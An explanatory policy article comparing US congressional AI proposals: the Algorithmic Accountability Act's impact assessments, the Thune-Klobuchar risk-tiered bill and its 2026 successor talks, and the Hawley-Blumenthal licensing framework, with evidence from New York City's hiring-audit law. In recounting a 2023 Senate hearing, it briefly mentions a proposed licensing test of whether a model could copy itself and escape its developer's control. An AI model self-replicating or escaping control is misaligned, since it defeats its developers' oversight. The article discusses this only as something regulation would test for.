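# Risk-tiered and licensing bills for AI in the US Congress: the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the Thune-Klobuchar bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal framework

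## What are the three proposals, and what would the oldest, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, require?

Between 2019 and 2023, members of the US Congress proposed three horizontal AI laws, which would each cover many industries instead of setting separate rules for medicine, finance or cars. The oldest is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, first introduced in April 2019. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for licensing AI developers. Two months later, Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill with more requirements for AI systems with greater impact. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

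Each proposal uses a different tool. Wyden, Booker and Clarke rely on the impact assessment, a company's documented study of how its system performs, whom it could harm and what the company has done to reduce the risk. Thune and Klobuchar add self-certification for their upper tier of systems, which means the company itself declares, without prior government approval, that its system meets a set standard. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing plan, a company would need a public body's permission to develop or release certain AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the usual comparison, bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots. Most remaining systems carry no new duties, and general-purpose models have their own rules.

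A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, which refers it to a committee, and most bills go no further. The committee may hold a markup, a session at which members amend the bill and vote on it, and then report it, which formally sends it to the full chamber. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. A Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills expire when it ends. The current Congress ends in January 2027.

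Two examples make the proposals easier to compare. In the first, a software vendor (the developer) builds a résumé-screening tool, and a retailer with $2 billion in annual revenue (the deployer) uses the tool's scores to decide which applicants to interview. The second is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model with the most advanced capabilities of its time. Its developer sells it to businesses and the public for tasks from writing code to answering medical questions.

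### Which companies and which decisions

Wyden introduced the current Algorithmic Accountability Act in the Senate as S. 2164 in June 2025, and Clarke introduced it in the House as H.R. 5511 that September. The Senate text, the U.S. Congress's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), centers on critical decisions, which have a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to certain services and opportunities, or on the cost or terms of those services and opportunities. These are education and vocational training, employment and the management of workers, essential utilities (which include internet access and transport), family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, could add comparable items by rule.

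An "automated decision system" is any software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", except for passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. The definition does not require machine learning, so a spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants would count. An "augmented critical decision process" is the whole procedure in which such a system helps make a critical decision. When the retailer collects résumés, scores them with the vendor's software and calls some applicants to interview, the software is the system and the whole routine is the process.

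The bill covers a company that runs such a process if it has averaged more than $50 million in annual gross receipts over three years, or more than $250 million in equity value. It also covers a company of any revenue that handles identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices to build or run these systems. For a company that supplies a system to one of these larger firms, the thresholds drop to $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, if the supplier built the system for critical decisions or reasonably expects a large customer to use it for them. Developers are covered because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes offering a system for sale or licence.

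The bill covers only companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, and the FTC Act exempts banks. A bank would therefore not have to assess its own lending model, while an online lender without a bank charter would have to assess the same model.

### The résumé tool under the Act

The FTC would have two years from enactment to write regulations, which would take effect two years after that. From then on, the vendor would have to assess its software, and the retailer its hiring process, before the tool goes into use and for as long as it stays in use.

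The retailer would first describe how its recruiters used to sort résumés, what harms or failures that method had, and why the company wants to replace it with software. It would consult its own staff and outsiders, such as advocates for groups the tool could disadvantage, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why.

The retailer would then have to test the tool. It would define good performance, measure the tool under test conditions and in real use, and compare the two, or explain why it could not. It would look for differences by race, sex, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, and by combinations of these, so far as it has the information. The bill allows proxies such as ZIP codes where a company has no direct record. The retailer would test privacy and security separately. It would also document where the data behind the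 tool came from, whether the people in it consented and how well they represent the applicants, much of which only the vendor could know.

The retailer must next evaluate whether applicants get clear notice that software will score them, and whether they can opt out, appeal a rejection, or find out which factor would have changed the result. The bill does not require the retailer to provide any of these.

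Finally, the retailer would list the likely material harms and what it did about each. For any harm it left in place, it would explain the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" that justifies doing so. It would also train the relevant staff and consider whether to rule out some uses of the tool. If it could not complete a step, for instance because it lacked information from the vendor, it would record that and explain why. Beyond documentation, the bill imposes one duty to act. A company must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate", in a timely manner, any likely material negative impact that has legal or similarly significant effects on people's lives. A company that sincerely tried and failed would seem to meet this duty.

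The full assessment stays with the company, which must keep it until three years after it retires the tool. The FTC gets a summary report before the tool is first used and another each year, covering test methods and results, differences between groups, data sources, harms and remedies. A searchable public FTC repository would name the retailer, describe the decision and any prohibited uses, list the data sources and the types of performance metric where possible, and link to any page where applicants can appeal or opt out. It would not have to include test results, so a rejected applicant could learn what kind of metric the retailer uses without seeing the results.

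### What the government could do about a bad tool

The bill neither requires the FTC to approve a system nor gives it power to block one. The first summary report is only a filing, so the retailer could start using the tool the day after sending it.

Enforcement would come after a violation, which the bill treats as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The company could face civil penalties, and state attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, normally after notifying the FTC. A court might well order the company to stop using a tool, since injunctions are common in FTC cases, but the ground would be a failure to assess, to report or to attempt a remedy. If a company had met those duties, stopping it from using a dangerous tool would require some other law, such as the federal ban on employment discrimination. The bill gives rejected applicants no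 right to sue. It also says that it does not preempt, or override, state laws, so stricter state and city rules would remain in force.

The bill would give the FTC a Bureau of Technology for this work, led by a chief technologist and with at least 50 staff within two years of enactment. It would also let the FTC hire 25 more people for its existing enforcement division.

### Whether the Act catches a frontier model

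The Algorithmic Accountability Act covers a general-purpose model only through the model's use. In *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Ron Wyden's office described the previous version as applying to generative AI systems when companies use them for critical decisions, and the 2025 definitions support this reading. If a retailer dropped its specialised tool and prompted a general-purpose model to rank résumés, its duties would not change.

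It is harder to say whether the bill would cover the model's developer. It would if the developer reasonably expects large customers to use the model for critical decisions, and a developer that markets its model to hospitals and personnel departments would find it hard to deny expecting this. Terms of use that forbid such uses might help it argue that it isn't covered. Even a covered developer would be assessing its model as a tool for making decisions about people. The listed steps include no test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A model sold purely for writing software would probably fall outside the bill.

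The House bill may be broader than the Senate's. According to an unofficial summary, Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, it replaces the Senate's two terms with a single "covered algorithm", which covers computation that creates products or ranks information as well as computation that makes or assists decisions. A frontier model fairly clearly fits that description.

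### From 2019 to 2025

Wyden (2019), introducing the original bill in the Senate, called it "a critical first step" against biased algorithmic decisions. That version covered "high-risk" systems and also required separate assessments of data protection. The sponsors rewrote it after speaking with dozens of experts and advocacy groups. Yvette Clarke's office, in *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), listed among the changes a clearer account of which algorithms and companies the bill covers, more detail on the reports, the public repository and the 75 new staff. *Democrats Propose Legislation Requiring Employers*, from the CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, noted that the 2022 text, unlike the earlier one, specifically addressed employment. The Senate bill has hardly changed since. The 2023 text in *Algorithmic Accountability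 Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, has the same definitions, thresholds and rulemaking duties as the 2025 one, and the main change in 2025 is the House bill's "covered algorithm".

No Republican has sponsored any version, and no version has had a committee vote. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan still listed no action after referral for the 2025 bills. The counts below include the lead sponsors and come from bill trackers and the sponsors' announcements: for 2019, LegiScan's *US SB1108* (2019) and *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019); for 2022, BillTrack50 (2022) and ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022); for 2023, AGORA and Ron Wyden's office; and for 2025, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) and its page on the House companion.

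| Version | Senate sponsors (all Democrats) | House sponsors (all Democrats) | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 32 | Senate: referral to committee, April 10, 2019. House: referral to subcommittee, April 11, 2019 |
| 2022 | 10 | 39 | Senate: referral to committee, February 3, 2022. House: referral to subcommittee, February 4, 2022 |
| 2023 | 12 | 15 at introduction | Senate: referral to committee, September 21, 2023. Both bills expired with that Congress |
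| 2025 | 8 | 31 | Senate: referral to committee, June 25, 2025. House: referral to committee, September 19, 2025 |

### The case for the Act and the case against

Supporters argue mainly that the public, themselves included, knows too little about how companies use algorithms. In the 2022 release from Yvette Clarke's office, Wyden said that using a flawed algorithm that discriminates is "just as bad" as refusing to rent someone a house because of skin color. But a rejected applicant sees only one outcome, and finding a pattern requires thousands. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, has backed the bill since 2019 and endorsed it again in EPIC (2025). In *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), EPIC called the bill a "critical baseline of understanding" about where companies use algorithms at sensitive points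 in people's lives. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America made a similar argument in a release from Yvette Clarke's office (2025), which described a "vast information imbalance" between individuals and the companies that use AI on them.

The fullest early critique, *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (New, 2019), came from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. It objected mainly to a law that singles out algorithms. It argued that if a decision can do serious harm, the same rules should apply whether a person or a program makes it, and that stricter rules for programs make software the riskier choice for companies even where it is fairer. The 2025 text partly addresses this objection by having the retailer first study its old hiring process and the known harms of that process, which allows some comparison between human and machine. But that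 duty arises only when a company brings in software. A retailer whose recruiters keep sorting résumés by hand, however badly, has no such duty. Supporters can fairly answer that a flaw in one vendor's software affects every client, while a single recruiter's prejudice does not spread that way. That is a reason to watch software more closely, but it does not remove the incentive to avoid it.

Cost is a more practical worry. New pointed out that developers revise software constantly and that a fresh assessment for each minor update would be unworkable. The current bill defines the assessment as ongoing study with a yearly report, and directs the FTC to consider the administrative burden and issue guidelines on which systems a company should assess first. These provisions deal with the problem of updates but don't show how much the retailer would spend. The Congressional Budget Office has had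 no occasion to estimate that, because it estimates a bill's costs when a committee reports it, and no committee has reported the Act.

On New's reading, the 2019 definitions were so broad that they could have required a clothing shop to carry out an assessment for counting its customers by gender. The list of critical decisions fixes that, but other vague phrases remain, including "to the extent possible", "likely material negative impact" and the duty to "attempt" a remedy. The sponsors leave much of the detail to FTC rules and guidance. That is defensible in a field that changes quickly, but neither the retailer nor a rejected applicant can tell from the bill alone how much harm is too much.

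### Evidence from New York City

New York City already applies the method on a smaller scale, to hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 warning threshold used in American employment practice. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post that result and keep using the tool.

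For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents at 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (roughly 5%) and notices from 13 (roughly 3%). A missing audit report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law applies only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions that people have reached. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets that test, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. An employer without a public audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers not to show. Nearly all the audits the investigators found reported ratios above 0.8, which *Null Compliance* suggests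 may also reflect employers' discretion.

Later evidence is also unfavourable. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, could find 44 public audit reports as of early November 2024, in a city with thousands of large employers. The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who advise employers, summarise the findings as "significant enforcement gaps".

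Some of these problems would not carry over to the federal bill. The retailer could not avoid the Act by giving the score less weight, because a system counts if its result is "a basis" for the decision. Vendors would also have to carry out assessments, whereas the city law binds only employers and employment agencies, who often cannot see inside the software. The FTC would have investigative powers, new staff and a central repository. *Null Compliance* found that enforcement in New York began only after complaints, and that each employer chose where to post its audit. But under the federal bill, companies would still make the first decision about whether the Act covered them, and the repository would list only those that filed, so the FTC would have to find the rest itself.

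Employers would also still have a reason not to look for discrimination in their tools. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty under the city law at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer may prefer not to know its test results, or at least not to publish them. Under the Act, the retailer's results would stay out of the public repository but would go to the FTC, which must make the summaries available to any federal agency with authority over the decision. The bill offers no protection from liability in return. New proposed such a trade in 2019, under which assessments would be voluntary and a company that met FTC guidelines would be presumed to have no ill intent and given perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix what the regulator found. But the employers with the worst tools would be the least likely to volunteer.

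## How would the Thune-Klobuchar bill sort AI systems, and what would each class owe?

Thune and Klobuchar's bill, S. 3312, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the higher-risk class, whereas the Algorithmic Accountability Act puts the same duties on every system that helps make a critical decision. The Department of Commerce would enforce S. 3312.

Thune introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), on November 15, 2023, with Klobuchar and four other senators, two from each party. The Senate Commerce Committee later replaced the whole text with its own, which the U.S. Senate printed on December 18, 2024. By then the bill had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors. It expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

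### The two classes

In the 2024 text, the lower class is the high-impact AI system. A system qualifies if it is deployed specifically to make, or to "substantially replace" human discretion in making, decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance. The use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate rights under the Constitution or federal law. Systems that only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency uses are exempt.

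The upper class, the critical-impact AI system, has the same exemption and covers three kinds of use:

- collecting or analysing biometric data, such as face scans, through identification systems without the person's consent
- running an operational part of infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has designated as critical, in any of six listed sectors that include transport, energy and communications
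- criminal-justice actions by a government or its contractor

To fall in the upper class, a system's use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. But the system can qualify by merely "facilitating" a human decision. Face-recognition software that suggests matches to a detective could therefore fall in the upper class, while a hiring tool that only advises a recruiter might not fall in the lower class.

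The duties for the upper class of systems would apply only to nongovernmental deployers. A contractor running face-recognition software for a police department would owe an assessment and a certificate, but the department would owe neither if it ran the same software itself. Neither class has a revenue threshold, so a ten-person company would have the same duties as a large one.

### Notices and transparency reports

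One duty would apply regardless of class. An online platform that uses generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, would have to clearly notify users of this before they interact with that content. The platform could let users choose to see the notice only once. The duty would start 180 days after enactment.

The deployer of a high-impact system would send the Secretary of Commerce a transparency report before deployment and every year after that, with an update whenever it materially changed the system's purpose or the type of data it uses. The report would cover the deployer's policies for managing AI risk, its methods for measuring risk, how it sets priorities and responds to problems, and the system's capabilities and intended uses. The deployer could leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill would not require the deployer to report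 selection rates by race or sex, or the Secretary to publish the reports.

Developers must give deployers the information needed for the report, including the sources of the training data, the model's size and architecture, its known or foreseeable risks, and its permitted and prohibited uses.

A company that already manages risk under another federal agency's rules or guidance would count as compliant. A bank that follows its supervisor's risk-management guidance, for example, might have nothing more to file.

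### Assessments and certificates for the upper class

A company deploying a critical-impact system would have to complete a risk management assessment at least 30 days before launch and update it at least every two years. The assessment would cover much the same four subjects as the transparency report, but the company would have to show how it addresses each one through documented testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). The company would decide how much risk management it needs based on its own "risk tolerance".

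After finishing its assessment, a company has 90 days to send the Secretary a report outlining it. A company that finished 30 days before launch could file as late as 60 days after launch. The Secretary may ask for more information but may not keep a system off the market because of what the report contains.

The second duty is to self-certify compliance with testing standards written by the Secretary of Commerce. An advisory committee of up to 15 people, including members from universities, AI companies, consumer groups and technology-sector unions, would review each draft, and the public could comment. The Secretary could also adopt an existing standard from a private standards body. The department would have a year to produce a three-year plan, and could not issue any standards until it had submitted that plan to the committee and to Congress. Each standard would normally take effect between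 six months and a year after publication. The bill sets no deadline for the first standard, and companies would have nothing to certify until one exists.

Once a standard is in force, the company certifies to the Secretary that its system complies. It may not do so if reasonable care would have revealed that the certification was false or misleading in an important respect. The 2024 text drops "self" from the section's heading and requires the department to plan "a mechanism for determining compliance", which might include outside checks, but the company still issues the certificate. When a standard covers a subject in the assessment, the company no longer has to answer the Secretary's requests for information about it.

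### Penalties, and when the Secretary could stop a system

For most violations, a company first gets a chance to correct the problem. A deployer that has filed no transparency report gets a notice and an order to file, and the Secretary may seek penalties only if 15 days pass without a report. Platforms that omit the generative AI notice also get 15 days. If a system fails a testing standard, the Secretary orders a remedy and may take further action if the company's response is insufficient. The bill sets no fixed period for that response.

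The fine is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product involved, whichever is greater. The bill fines only deployers of high-impact and critical-impact systems. A developer that withheld information from its customers, or a social network that skipped the notice, would seem to face no fine unless it also deployed a system in one of those two classes.

The Secretary could ban a company from deploying a system only after finding that it had intentionally violated the law. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a violation of the certification rules, but only if a standard already exists.

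### What the committee changed

| Provision | As introduced, November 2023 | As reported, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact system | Built specifically to make decisions about access to housing, work and so on | Deployed specifically to make those decisions or substantially replace human discretion |
| Rights condition for that class | Significant risk to constitutional rights | Violation of constitutional rights or federal law |
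| "Significant risk" | Severe, intense, probable and long-lasting, all together | Severe, intense or long-lasting harm, or a high probability of substantial harm |
| Infrastructure in the upper class | All critical infrastructure, and space-based infrastructure | Operational parts of critical infrastructure in six sectors |
| Generative AI notice | Public websites and apps, except small operators and nonprofit research | Platforms mainly for user-generated content |
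| Transparency report | Facts about the system, including tests before deployment | Mostly the company's process for managing risk |
| Ban after an intentional violation | Critical-impact systems only | Both classes |
| Power to investigate | Not stated | Stated, including after a third party's complaint |
| Alternative to the $300,000 fine | Twice the value of the transaction | Twice the value of the AI product |

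The amendment widened the lower class and strengthened enforcement, but it made the transparency report less informative about the tool itself. Under the 2024 text, a company would describe how it evaluates its systems, rather than the tests it had run to ensure that its system was "safe, reliable, and effective", as in the 2023 text. The committee also rewrote the list of qualities that make AI trustworthy, replacing "fair with harmful bias managed" with respect for constitutional rights and compliance with federal law. A company could therefore describe its whole approach to risk without discussing bias that is legal.

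### The résumé tool

Whether the retailer's tool is high-impact depends partly on how recruiters use it. If the retailer interviews everyone above a cut-off score, the software has substantially replaced human discretion. If recruiters read every résumé with the score beside it, the retailer could argue that they still decide. The difference between these two uses would not matter under the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

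The condition about rights is harder to apply. A hiring tool rarely endangers anyone's safety, so it would have to qualify through its effect on rights. The 2023 text mentioned only constitutional rights, which mostly restrain governments. A private employer that discriminates usually breaks a statute, so the original bill might not have covered the tool. The 2024 text adds federal law, but it requires a violation of rights, where the earlier text required only a risk to them. Under a literal reading, the tool is high-impact only if it already breaks the law, so a retailer that filed a report would come close to admitting a violation. The Commerce Department or a court might well read the clause more loosely, since a reporting duty that applied only to admitted lawbreakers would make little sense, but a retailer could still cite the literal reading as a reason not to file.

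If the tool qualifies, a vendor that hosts the software and runs it for clients is a deployer and has to file the report. Once the vendor files, a retailer that uses the software unmodified is an "end user" and has no duties. If the vendor only hands over the software, the retailer files the report and the vendor supplies the information. A retailer that retrained the tool on its own hiring records would itself become a deployer. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, by contrast, would put duties on both companies.

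### The frontier model

Under the 2023 text, a general-purpose model was unlikely to count as high-impact, because developers don't build such models "with the intended purpose" of deciding who gets a job or a loan. The text referred once to a "critical-impact foundation model" without defining the term, and the committee removed the reference.

The change from "developed" to "deployed" brings in some uses of such models. If the retailer replaced its specialised tool with a frontier model to rank the résumés, it would be deploying a high-impact system, subject to the same doubt about rights. The model's developer would then have to give the retailer information on training data, size and architecture. Frontier developers often keep these details secret, but the bill's trade-secret protection names only deployers, so on its face a developer could not refuse. A utility that let the model control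 part of a power grid could be deploying a critical-impact system.

The model itself belongs to neither class. Its developer could sell it for writing code and answering medical questions without filing anything, since answering a question about symptoms does not decide anyone's access to health care. The developer would not have to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It also would not have to put the generative AI notice on its own chatbot site, because a chatbot is not mainly a forum for user content. The 2023 text would have required the notice there.

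The EU's AI Act places hiring, biometric identification, critical infrastructure and policing in one high-risk class, while S. 3312 puts hiring one class below the other three. S. 3312 bans no uses outright and has no equivalent of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which are strictest for the most capable ones.

### Praise and objections

Thune presented the bill as a set of basic rules that would protect consumers while limiting government intervention, and Klobuchar stressed safeguards for the riskiest uses, such as critical infrastructure. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the bill as "narrowly targeted". That description fits, because most business software would fall in neither class, and a company whose system fell in the lower class would have to do little more than file a yearly report.

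The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the same narrowness, especially the omission of general-purpose models. The committee's wording covers such a model when someone uses it in hiring or lending. It does not address dangers that come from the model's own abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, because these can arise in any use.

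The institute also criticised the right to cure, which lets a company fix a violation before any penalty. This right is easy to defend for late reports, since the government mainly wants the report, but a company that expects a warning before any penalty has little reason to file until it gets one. To send that warning, the department would first have to discover the unreported system. The bill's main deterrent to deliberate delay is its ban for intentional violations, which requires proof of intent.

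The institute complained that the government could not bar an unacceptable system. The sponsors wrote that limit into the bill, which explicitly forbids the Secretary to block a system because of its assessment. A company could accurately report that its grid-control software sometimes fails dangerously and still launch it. Testing standards would eventually narrow this gap, because the Attorney General could then go to court over a system that failed them, but the gap would remain for the first years after enactment.

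The institute also considered the fines too low. For a retailer with $2 billion in revenue, a $300,000 fine is 0.015% of a year's sales. A fine of twice the product's value could be much larger for an expensive system, but the bill doesn't explain how to value software that a company built for itself or licenses as part of a larger package.

### The 2026 draft

By September 2026 Thune, now Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar were negotiating a successor with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. AI labs and advocacy groups were commenting on draft language, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted on September 14 that no text was public. The talks stalled later that month, and no text appears to have become public by early December. Outsiders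 therefore know of the terms only from unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks, chiefly through Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and all the reported terms were still under negotiation.

Two aides told Rozen that developers would have a "duty of care", and one said companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The bill would apply only to the most capable models. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. S. 3312 had no such preemption clause.

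The 2026 draft replaces classes of use with a test of what the model can do. Under S. 3312, a company's duties begin when it puts a system to a listed use, and they fall mainly on the deployer. The draft would instead place duties on the developer before release, regardless of how its customers intend to use the model. That is the more sensible point to intervene for catastrophic risks, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone deploys it for a listed use, and someone who wants to make a pathogen will not file a transparency report. The draft would not cover the résumé tool at all, even if it treated applicants unfairly. The preemption clause, as the aides described it, would probably not override state and city hiring laws.

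The reported terms do not specify how the draft would identify the most advanced models. If the test is relative, the law could stop covering a model when stronger ones appear, even though the model was no less dangerous. A fixed threshold would avoid that but would cover more models as the technology improved, including those of small developers.

It is also unclear who would have to go to court first. If the government needed a judge's order to block a model, the developer could release it while the case went on. If the government could act alone, the developer would have to wait. Either power would be weaker than a licence, because a developer could release its model unless the government stepped in. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, said that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had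 objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. Anthropic also wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks.

Testing was also unresolved. Klobuchar told Reuters that developers should have to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to enable cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons.

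In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked for, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the letter (ARI 2026). A duty of care alone would not provide government-set standards, because each developer would decide for itself what care requires until a regulator or a court disagreed. The reported preemption clause directly conflicts with the request to let states go further.

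## How would the Hawley-Blumenthal licence work, and what replaced it?

Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal was an outline of roughly 500 words, not a bill. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They announced the outline on September 8, 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill they eventually introduced, in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in government testing, but it has no licensing requirement.

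### The five parts of the framework

In the text from Sen. Blumenthal's office, the first part of the framework would require companies to register with a new, independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. It could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules meant to keep the industry from controlling the body.

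The other four parts cover much more than licensing:

- People could sue AI companies for harms such as privacy breaches and civil-rights violations, and the oversight body could take action too. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, does not cover AI. It would also ban some harms directly, including fake sexual images of real people made without their consent.
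- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights.
- Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with AI. A public database would list models and serious incidents.
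- Companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

### What the senators left open

The framework does not define "sophisticated". If GPT-4 had become a permanent threshold, the licence would now cover many models, including small ones that cost little to train.

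It is also unclear whether the licence belongs to the company or to the model. The text mentions "companies seeking licenses", which suggests one licence per company. A licensed developer could then release new models without applying again, as long as it kept its programmes running. If each model needed a licence, as each new drug needs approval, the oversight body would have to make a decision before every release.

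The listed conditions concern procedures, such as having a testing programme, and the framework sets no result that a model must achieve. It also gives no grounds for refusing or withdrawing a licence, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the government would have to define key elements before it could properly license AI developers. Such gaps are normal in an outline, but they make it impossible to tell whether the licence would have kept dangerous models off the market or only required developers to register.

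### The hearings behind it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for licensing when he testified before the subcommittee on May 16, 2023. His plan, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), was more demanding than the one the senators later published. He wanted independent audits, specific tests that a model must pass before release, and an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Altman said the plan was meant for more powerful future systems, since the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency.

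Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could identify the models that need a licence. Altman answered that the easiest way would be to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, though the threshold would have to change over time. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, but thought it would be harder to write.

The other two witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer must show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence.

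Hawley was doubtful too, saying that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate. He asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Four months later, the framework included both an agency and a right to sue.

In July the subcommittee heard from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). On September 12, four days after the framework came out, it heard from Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). In his written testimony, excerpted in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step".

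### The case for a licence

A licence can prevent harm, whereas fines and lawsuits usually follow it. Acting afterwards may be good enough for a biased résumé tool, since a court can compensate rejected applicants, but no court can undo the release of a pathogen. Marcus was also worried that a chatbot can reach 100 million people before anyone outside the company has examined it, and he wanted outside scientists to review such products first.

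Licensing would also give the government information and leverage. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and a company that needs a licence has a strong reason to share what it knows. Graham argued that an agency able to take away a licence could put a company out of business. The Thune-Klobuchar bill's $300,000 fine is a small threat by comparison. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy supported licences for models like GPT-4 and the oversight body's role in assessing the state of the technology.

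Events in 2026 added an argument for licensing that nobody made at the May hearing. The executive branch had begun to restrict access to some frontier models without a licensing law. In a letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026) in August, senators objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked for a clear public framework. In another letter, Sen. Schiff's office (2026) asked what standards the administration used to decide that a model was risky enough to restrict. A licensing statute could make those standards public and let a developer contest a refusal, though the 2023 framework would have needed much more text to do either.

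### The case against

The most common objection is that licensing protects large companies from smaller rivals. Altman and Marcus both raised it in May 2023, and support from OpenAI and Microsoft did not remove the suspicion. The objection is fairly weak for frontier models, because few companies can afford to train one anyway. It is much stronger for high-risk uses, where the framework has no size threshold, so a ten-person vendor of face-recognition software would need the same programmes as Microsoft.

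Open models are harder to license because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run or alter a copy. A regulator could withdraw the developer's licence but could not recall the copies. Any control would have to come before publication, and a university or volunteer group that gives its model away earns nothing from it to pay for compliance. Altman wanted lighter rules for less capable open models, which would help most such groups but leave the problem unsolved for the most capable open models, where a mistake would matter most.

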